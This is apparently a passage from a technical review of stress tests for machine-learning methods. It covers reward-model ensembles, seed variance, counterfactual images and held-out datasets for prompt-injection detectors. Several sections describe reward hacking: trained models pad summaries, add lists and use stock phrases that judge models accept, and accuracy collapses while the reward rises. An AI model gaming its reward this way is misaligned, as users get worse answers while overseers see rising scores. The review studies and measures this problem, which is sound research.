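| 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2 | 0 | −6 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The mean corrects the small error but not the large one. If each member gave a score of 10 to a different 1% of answers, the mean would overrate 5% of all answers. Best-of-64 would then return a worthless answer 96% of the time, compared with 47% for a single member. The minimum would avoid all these errors, but it also gives a good answer a low score if just one member is too strict. In the last row, none of the rules helps because all members make the same error, so an ensemble needs members that err on different answers.

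Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If five members all give an answer 0.8, their disagreement is zero whether the answer deserves 0.8 or deserves 0.3 and all five overrate it by 0.5.

By the error decomposition for averaged ensembles, the mean score still contains the errors its members share. If its error averages zero before selection, with variance $v$ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, choosing the highest-scoring of $n$ answers (best-of-$n$) can raise the average error to at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$, or 2.9 standard deviations at $n = 64$. If the members' errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, using infinitely many members instead of one would lower this bound by only 29%.

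In an experiment with four real reward models, Afrin and Shihab estimated that the four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true number may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned model, and that model's own mistakes look like errors shared by all four.

### Coste and colleagues: a larger reward model as the truth

Coste and colleagues followed a set-up by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They trained much smaller reward models on these labels, and in some experiments flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five members, which started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the initial values of the output layer and the order of the training data.

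With $n$ increased to 12,500 (8.4 nats), ensembles improved the gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did over-optimise with noisy labels.

These gains are measured at the end of the search, so they depend on how far the search goes. If a single model's results peak earlier and then decline, part of the ensemble's gain comes from that decline. A developer who could stop at the single model's peak would gain less by switching to an ensemble.

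With PPO, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. The KL divergences for PPO and best-of-$n$ are not directly comparable, because the two methods change the model differently and Coste and colleagues calculated them differently.

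### Eisenstein and colleagues: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences instead. They pretrained a T5 language model five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. A pretraining seed determines the network's starting values and which part of the pretraining text it sees. On TL;DR, a task of summarising Reddit posts, the 25 models of the largest size had a mean held-out accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

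They agreed much less about selected answers. The table shows how highly three kinds of reward model rate the summaries that one of them selected:

| $n$ | The model that selected | Same pretraining, other fine-tuning seed | Different pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

About 76% of the improvement remains when reward models with a different pretraining seed score the answers, at both $n = 4$ and $n = 64$. The overstatement grows in absolute terms, but the improvement shows no sign of reversing, so $n = 64$ is a fairly mild test for these models.

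Eisenstein and colleagues measured quality with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences. In the next table, the win rate is the share of prompts on which this reward model scores the selected answer higher than one from the starting model. Both ensembles average the scores of their five members.

| Reward model | Win rate, summaries, $n = 64$ | Win rate, dialogue, $n = 32$ |
|---|---|---|
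| Single | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Different pretraining seeds more than doubled the ensemble's gain on summaries, from 2.0 to 4.7 points. The mean did at least as well as the minimum in these comparisons, unlike in Coste and colleagues' results with noisy labels. The much smaller $n$ may explain the difference.

Reinforcement learning optimizes harder against the reward model. The next table shows the judge's scores on TL;DR for a single reward model and for an ensemble whose members have different pretraining seeds, at two sizes.

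| KL penalty $\lambda$ | Single, 220M | Ensemble, 220M | Gain | Single, 3B | Ensemble, 3B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | 0.00 | −0.74 | −0.74 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.37 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.34 | 0.12 | 1.59 | 2.00 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −0.82 | 0.97 | 1.73 | 2.37 | 0.64 |

At both sizes, the gain grows as optimisation gets stronger. But the largest gain in the table, 0.97, occurs where the small ensemble is itself over-optimised and scores worse than it does with a penalty of 0.1. A stress test of this kind should therefore report both scores as well as the gain.

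At the larger size and the weakest penalty, an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds scored 2.36, almost the same as the ensemble with different pretraining seeds. But the same penalty can leave two models at different distances from the starting point. When Eisenstein and colleagues plotted reward against divergence from that point, the ensembles with different pretraining seeds consistently had the better trade-off on TL;DR and dialogue.

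### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes that every ensemble member rewarded. After reinforcement learning with different pretraining seeds:

- About half of the dialogue answers contained lists, compared with 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long and copied passages about twice as long from the original post.
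- News summaries, which the reward models scored for factual consistency, became shorter and left out numbers.

The members all learned from the same preference data, some of which slightly favoured long or copied summaries. Far from the training data, they all extended this bias in the same direction, so disagreement between them didn't reveal it. Training with different random seeds can't remove a bias that comes from the shared data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) points to pretraining as another source of bias, which members built on the same base model would share.

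### Newer ensembles

The members of an ensemble should share fewer errors if they are different language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, without giving it the correct answers. Four language models from different families, including the model being trained, judged whether each answer was correct, and the reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose at first, but with long training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, as also happened with a single judge.

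An average of log-probabilities already drops sharply when one judge gives a low probability. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 90% and the fourth gives 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given 29%. The collapse therefore suggests that most of the judges shared the weakness, and Rentschler and Roberts found stock phrases that most of them accepted. Showing a single judge the correct answer on 1% of the training prompts largely prevented the collapse. For checkable tasks, a few true labels may therefore help more than extra judges.

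Afrin and Shihab also used GSM8K, with 32 candidate answers per problem. An ensemble of five reward models picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single reward model did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. No other way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain mean. The test had only 120 problems, so one more correct answer would change a score by 0.8 points, and the language model was weak, solving only 3% of items.

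Other work reduces the computation ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three output heads on one shared network did about as well as three separate reward models. HyRe's personalised reward models also share a network in this way. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of small add-on modules resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output heads. Sharing more of the network to save computation may therefore lead an ensemble's members to make more of the same errors.

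Retraining the reward model on new human feedback adds the selected answers to its training data. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

### Do benchmark scores predict performance under selection?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can pick the one correct answer out of four on most of its 1,865 prompts. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling on tasks such as maths and coding. In that sampling, all the reward models chose from answers by the same language model, and $n = 16$ allows only 1.8 nats of divergence from that model.

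The benchmark was much less informative about PPO. Among 17 reward models, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results if they came from the same model lineage as the language model being trained. Top-scoring reward models from another lineage often brought no improvement. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-$n$, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues note that the spread of the scores a reward model assigns also matters, and a ranking does not show this spread.

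Benchmarks also predict downstream results only weakly for personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its own benchmark has rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-$n$ results and 0.37 with PPO results, while two alternative benchmarks have correlations of at most 0.14.

### What counts as the truth

Each of these studies needs a measure of quality that the optimisation doesn't use:

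| Study | Strength of optimisation | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | $n$ up to 12,500; PPO with several KL penalties | 7B gold reward model |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | $n$ up to 64; $\lambda$ from 0.5 down to 0.01 | larger reward model; prompted language model |
| Malik and colleagues | $n = 16$; PPO | scores on standard tasks |
| Rentschler and Roberts | length of training | correct GSM8K answers |
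| Afrin and Shihab | $n$ up to 32 | correct GSM8K answers |

In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the gold model's scores are correct by definition. If it overrates long answers and the smaller models learn to do the same, longer answers count as real improvements. Eisenstein and colleagues' first judge has a similar problem because it was trained on the same preferences as the reward models it judges. They therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those preferences, to compare answers. These comparisons confirmed that ensembles did better than single reward models, but revealed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning.

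Correct answers to maths problems avoid this dependence, but they don't measure other qualities, such as whether an explanation is clear. Even a reliable overall score can miss a problem. In robot experiments, *CriticHack* (2026) found that optimising against a learned reward increased task success but also made one type of failure more common. It measured both from the simulator's state, independently of the reward.

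## How to build a stress test and report its result

The reward-model experiments increased optimisation strength in steps and compared an ensemble with a single model at each step. The same design works for other violations of the i.i.d. assumption, as long as the evaluator changes nothing else that affects the scores.

### The procedure

1. Name the assumption in a form that could be false. "The labelled examples come from the same mix of slides as the test images" is testable, whereas "the data are i.i.d." is too vague.
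2. Change one property of the data that breaks this assumption.
3. Keep the test examples the same. If the change requires different examples, match them on class and on anything else that affects difficulty.
4. Freeze the hyperparameters, the decision threshold and the stopping rule before looking at the changed data.
5. Run the baseline on exactly the same data.
6. Repeat at several levels of severity, starting from zero.

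| Violation | Manipulation | What stays fixed | Quantity to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few clusters in the test set | Take the images from fewer slides | number of images, class proportions | spread of the gain over repeated draws |
| Dependent order | Bunch examples by class, video track or date | the examples themselves | gain against average number of classes per batch |
| Drift after adaptation | Take the adaptation sample from an earlier period | test data, sample size | gain against the time between the two |
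| Adaptation sample from one source | Take all the labels from one slide | number of labels, class proportions, test slides | difference between the two gains |
| Different mix rate | Resample the unlabelled images | test data, sample size, class proportions | gain against mix rate |
| Selection by the model | Raise $n$ in best-of-$n$ | prompts, language model, independent judge | true quality of both methods' answers |

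Freezing the settings prevents the evaluator from tuning them to hide the effect of the violation. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), which compares detectors of instructions that attackers hide in a language model's input, kept all shifted data out of feature design, training, model selection and threshold tuning. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation that goes further by using a single threshold, set at a low false-positive rate, for every dataset.

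A frozen test measures what happens to a user who doesn't know about the violation. It can heavily penalize methods such as NOTE, whose best learning rate depends on the order of the data. A second run, with the same number of tuning trials for the method and the baseline, shows how much tuning can recover, which may be little. In one experiment in the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, when an automatic tool supplied the group labels, validation scores had no meaningful relation to test scores, so choosing a model by its validation score was about as good as choosing at random.

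### The share of the gain that remains

Write $T_s$ for the test data at severity $s$, with $s = 0$ for the i.i.d. version, and $G(s)$ for the gain on $T_s$. The evaluator should report $G(s)$ at each severity, together with

$$R(s) = \frac{G(s)}{G(0)}, \qquad s^* = \min\{s : G(s) = 0\}.$$

$R(s)$ is the share of the original gain that remains at severity $s$, and $s^*$ is the severity at which the gain reaches zero. The share is a simple calculation proposed here, not an established measure.

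Suppose a method adapts to unlabelled photographs from a camera trap and starts afresh at each of 40 cameras. In the i.i.d. version, the photographs are random draws from the camera's whole year. The stressed versions replace some of them with long bursts. With invented scores:

| Share of photographs from bursts | Baseline | Method | Gain | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 78 | 8 | 100% |
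| 25% | 68 | 73 | 5 | 63% |
| 50% | 65 | 66 | 1 | 13% |
| 75% | 63 | 60 | −3 | −38% |

At 50% bursts, the baseline has lost five points. Because the baseline doesn't adapt, this drop measures how much harder the burst photographs are. The method's gain over the baseline has fallen from 8 points to 1, which measures how much that gain depends on independent photographs. Interpolating between the last two rows suggests that the gain reaches zero at about 56% bursts. A user whose cameras produce 30% bursts could still expect a benefit.

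A baseline that does not adapt to the target data is easier to interpret. If it did adapt, its drop in performance would reflect both the difficulty of the data and the dependence between samples.

The share is unreliable when the original gain is small, because noise dominates the ratio. It has no useful meaning when the original gain is zero or negative, as for LAME on shuffled images. A change in difficulty can also lower the share, even if the method still removes the same fraction of the baseline's errors. In the first row, that fraction is 27%. If the stressed data were so easy that the baseline scored 90, removing 27% of its errors would gain only 2.7 points, and the share would be 33%. If both models fall to chance, the gain disappears for a reason that has little to do with the method. Reports should therefore always give the two scores next to the share.

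### An interval for the gain

Suppose the gain has a standard deviation of 12 points across cameras at every severity. With 40 cameras, the standard error of the average gain is $12/\sqrt{40} = 1.9$ points, and a 95% interval is ±3.8 points. The average gain is then 8 ± 3.8 points without bursts and 1 ± 3.8 points at 50%.

To estimate the fall in the gain, the evaluator should subtract one gain from the other for each camera. If a camera's two gains have a correlation of 0.5, these differences also have a standard deviation of 12, so the fall is 7 ± 3.8 points. The method clearly depends on the assumption, but the data don't show whether any of its gain remains without it.

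The share is far less precise. Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a ratio, gives −52% to 54%. The zero point could be anywhere from about 33% bursts to beyond the end of the sweep. A cluster bootstrap over cameras would give similar intervals without assuming a normal distribution.

These calculations work because the method restarts at each camera. If it adapted along one long stream, its mistakes at one camera would affect its results at the next, and the evaluator would need several separately generated streams.

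### Variation between training runs

An interval computed over cameras does not account for randomness in training. D'Amour and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 image classifier on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They tested each model on ordinary images, on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C at the highest severity, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

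| Test data | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |

Two runs of the same pipeline would typically differ by about 3.4 points on pixelated images. If a method beats its baseline by three points on those images, with one run of each, the lead may be due to the random seed. Reducing the standard error of that gain to one point would take about 12 runs each of the method and the baseline. Accuracy on ordinary images had no clear correlation with accuracy on corrupted ones, so it can't be used to identify the lucky runs.

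Stressed subsets are often small, which makes their scores noisy. D'Amour and colleagues tested ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions and found that accuracy varied more between copies on some skin types than it did overall. To check whether this was noise, they shuffled the skin-type tags among the test images many times and recalculated the variation. Accuracy on random subsets of the same size often varied as much as it did on the 437 images of skin type II ($p = 0.29$), but rarely as much as on the 798 images of type IV ($p = 0.03$). The type IV result is weak evidence, since with four skin types the probability of at least one such result by chance is about 11%, and D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

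The same shuffle can test whether a method's gain is unusually low in a subgroup. If the images form clusters, the evaluator should shuffle the tags of whole clusters.

### Breaking one assumption at a time

A method usually relies on several assumptions. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, break four of them separately in simulations. The task is to estimate how large a model's errors will be at a new hospital before anyone uses it there. The evaluator has unlabelled patients from the new hospital and patients from the old one, where only those whose doctors ordered a certain test have labels.

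Ulichney and Coston compare four estimators of the model's average loss. Their own estimator corrects for both the different patients and the missing labels, using weights and a model of the loss. A "plug-in" estimator uses only the weights. The other two each correct for only one of the problems.

| Assumption | How they broke it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded features explain who has a label | A hidden variable affects both labelling and outcomes | All four become biased; theirs and the plug-in do best under mild to moderate violations |
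| Covariate shift: $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same | Outcomes change at the new hospital only | All four become biased; theirs and the plug-in do best |
| Overlap: every kind of source patient can have a label | No labels in an extreme part of the source | Only the estimator that corrects just for missing labels becomes biased |
| The density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is bounded | More target patients of a kind that is rare in the source | Theirs has the lowest bias and error |

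The comparison is between estimators, but the same design can be used for classifiers. It shows why a ranking is not enough, because the proposed estimator is among the best in every row, yet its error grows in the first two.

In a separate sweep, Ulichney and Coston increased the spread of the target inputs. The bias of the estimator that corrects only for missing labels shrank, but only because the true loss rose toward an estimate that had started too high and did not change. A plot of the bias alone would have made the estimator look robust.

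Violating assumptions one at a time can also miss their combined effect. In an experiment with features of real hospital patients and simulated outcomes, the estimator for missing labels was approximately unbiased when the patients were alike, but biased when labels were missing and the patients also differed. It therefore makes sense to combine the violations most likely to occur together, after the sweeps that vary one violation at a time. The simulations draw every patient independently, so they don't test the effect of clusters, such as patients of the same doctor.

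### Counterfactual images and real scanners

The artificial violations in all such tests may not resemble real ones. Brightening an X-ray doesn't make it look as if it came from another scanner. Developers also often train on brightened images, which makes a model look more robust than it is.

In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) use a generative model instead. The model encodes an image as hidden variables, replaces the recorded scanner type with another, and decodes the same hidden variables into a new image. Ideally, the patient's anatomy stays the same and only the scanner's effect changes. They also change the patient's recorded sex this way.

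They then compared the results with real images from the other scanner or sex. For chest X-rays, where the task was to detect pneumonia, they matched the real images to the original test set on pneumonia status and age group. For mammograms, where the task was to grade breast density, they matched on density. The generated and real test sets therefore had the same size and class proportions.

| Change | Correlation with the real change in performance | Best simple perturbation | Same direction as the real change |
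|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-ray | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Recorded sex, chest X-ray | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Both, chest X-ray | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Scanner, mammogram | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

The size of the change was harder to predict. For X-rays from Philips scanners, the prediction's average error was 0.017, compared with at least 0.041 for the simple perturbations. For one of the three mammography scanners, the error was 0.031, compared with 0.033 for the best simple perturbation, so the prediction's advantage there was almost entirely in giving the direction of the change.

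High correlations across scanners also don't guarantee that the test can compare two methods on one scanner. The first row covers 18 results, nine for each of two scanners. Performance fell on one scanner and rose on the other. If that was true of every classifier, 81 of the 153 pairs of results are in the right order because they compare different scanners. Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, would then be about 0.53 even if the order within each scanner were random. The reported value is 0.49. The generated images therefore predicted which scanner would reduce performance, but perhaps not which classifiers it would affect more. Kendall's $\tau$ was higher for recorded sex (0.70) and for both changes together (0.83).

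For a stress test of a gain, the best check is to compare the gain on the artificial shift with the gain on at least one real, matched shift. Another check is a placebo, which runs images through the generator without changing the scanner. If the gain still changes, the generator's own blurring or artefacts are part of the effect. For a sweep, one can measure the manipulated property, such as the number of classes per batch, in real data to see which severities occur in practice.

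Generated images have limits too. Stammel and colleagues trained the generator on images from the target scanners, so it can't produce images like those from a scanner that nobody has data from. It also relies on an assumed causal graph in which scanner type and recorded sex affect the image but not each other.

### Searching for subsets that reverse the ranking

Another way to avoid artificial changes is to look for trouble in the real test set. Models with higher source accuracy usually have higher target accuracy too. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for subsets of the target data where the opposite is true. Their method, OODSelect, works like this:

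1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the source data.
2. Record each model's source accuracy and which target examples it gets right.
3. Choose a subset size $S$ and give each target example $j$ an inclusion weight $u_j$ between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathrm{corr}\bigl(a_{\text{source}},\, a_{\text{target}}(u)\bigr) + \lambda\Bigl(S - \sum_j u_j\Bigr)^2,$$

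where $a_{\text{source}}$ lists the models' source accuracies and $a_{\text{target}}(u)$ their accuracies on the weighted target examples, both on a transformed scale. The second term keeps the subset at the chosen size.

The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Target data | Examples | Largest subset | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 1,800 |
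| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 710 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 944 |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 2,980 |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 2,804 |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for the full target set and −0.60 for the subset.

With so many examples to choose from, a search could by chance find subsets that reverse the correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore measured the correlation on models not used in the search. The reversal remained. On the X-rays, it was weaker but still present when the two sets of models came from different architecture families. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to outliers, showed the same pattern. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation.

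Label errors are a more serious concern, because they would also reverse the ranking for new models. A better model is more likely to give the true answer, which counts as a mistake if the label is wrong. In a binary task, suppose a model has accuracy $a$ on correctly labelled examples and a share $m$ of the subset has the wrong label. Its measured accuracy is

$$(1-m)\,a + m\,(1-a) = m + (1-2m)\,a,$$

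which falls as $a$ rises only if more than half of the labels are wrong. For the X-rays, that would mean at least 27,500 errors, or 38% of the whole target set, so label errors alone are an unlikely explanation there. The search could manage with fewer by combining them with X-rays on which all models do equally well. The 250 sketches in PACS are easier to explain in this way.

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested the most frequently misclassified examples and found correlations near zero. They conclude that OODSelect does not simply pick difficult or mislabelled examples. This control gives limited support, because almost every model fails on those examples, which leaves little variation in accuracy to correlate with anything. Experts could check this more directly by relabelling random samples from inside and outside the selected subset without knowing which is which.

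To use such a subset as a stress test, the evaluator should exclude both the method and the baseline from the search. Even then, any method that raises source accuracy is at a disadvantage, because the search selected examples on which models with higher source accuracy do badly. A baseline with the same source accuracy as the method would make the comparison fairer.

### Holding out whole datasets

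For a collection of datasets, a grouped split holds out one whole dataset at a time. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses this split to test detectors of malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a language model reveal a password. The detectors are simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input.

With 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, the main detector had an AUC of 0.996 on random splits and 0.912 on held-out datasets. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so identifying a prompt's dataset is often enough to classify it. A classifier trained to identify the dataset was right 96.6% of the time. On five datasets with a more even mixture of both classes, the gap between random splits and held-out datasets was still 12.5 points. Reweighting the training data made accuracy on held-out datasets slightly worse,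 and the best of seven attempted remedies added 0.7 points.

Fomin treats the prompts as independent when computing a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the AUC on held-out datasets. The 17 held-out datasets (Fomin merged two of the 18) are a better unit for computing an interval. Their average accuracy is 80.6%, and the variation between them gives an interval of about ±8.4 points.

The same calculation changes the comparison with a detector that Fomin trained on a sparse version of the activations, in which each feature should ideally represent one concept. Across all prompts, the original detector is 7.3 points more accurate, but 5.3 of those points come from one dataset of 15,000 prompts, where it leads by 37 points. Averaged over datasets, its lead is 4.2 ± 5.4 points, so it might not hold for a new collection. On another language model, the sparse version did better.

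Holding out a dataset changes the style of the prompts, the type of attack and often the class proportions together, so an evaluator can't tell which change caused a drop in performance. It also leaves less training data, which the evaluator could control for by training a second detector after removing the same number of random prompts. Fomin found that about 10% of prompts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another dataset. An evaluator should remove such copies before holding out a dataset.

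The choice of what to hold out also determines how severe the test is. Accuracy on harmful requests was 71.1% when one dataset at a time was left out of training, but 44.6% when Fomin removed the whole category. Comparing a method with a baseline at both levels would show whether its gain persists in the more severe test.

### Tuning to a published test

Once a stress test is public, researchers can tune their methods to pass it. If a team tries 20 equally good versions of a method, and each measured gain has an independent error with a standard error of 1.9 points, the version with the highest measured gain will appear about 3.5 points better than it is. Versions tested on the same cameras share some of their errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

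A test defined by a procedure is easier to protect against tuning than one defined by a fixed list. The organisers can publish the procedure for bunching images, let developers practise on some cameras, and run the final scoring once on other cameras with a new random order. If the gain is much smaller on the new cameras, the developers have probably tuned to the practice version. A fixed list, such as the subsets that Salaudeen and colleagues released, can't be redrawn this way unless someone repeats the search on new target data.

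New cameras and new random orders can't reveal that a method handles only the type of i.i.d. violation in the public test. To detect this, the organisers need to hold back a different type. For example, if the public test groups images by class, the held-back test could contain near-duplicate frames. A new draw of the class-grouped test would not have exposed RoTTA's weakness to such duplicates. Developers can help by reporting how many versions of their method they tried and which stress tests they used while choosing between them.
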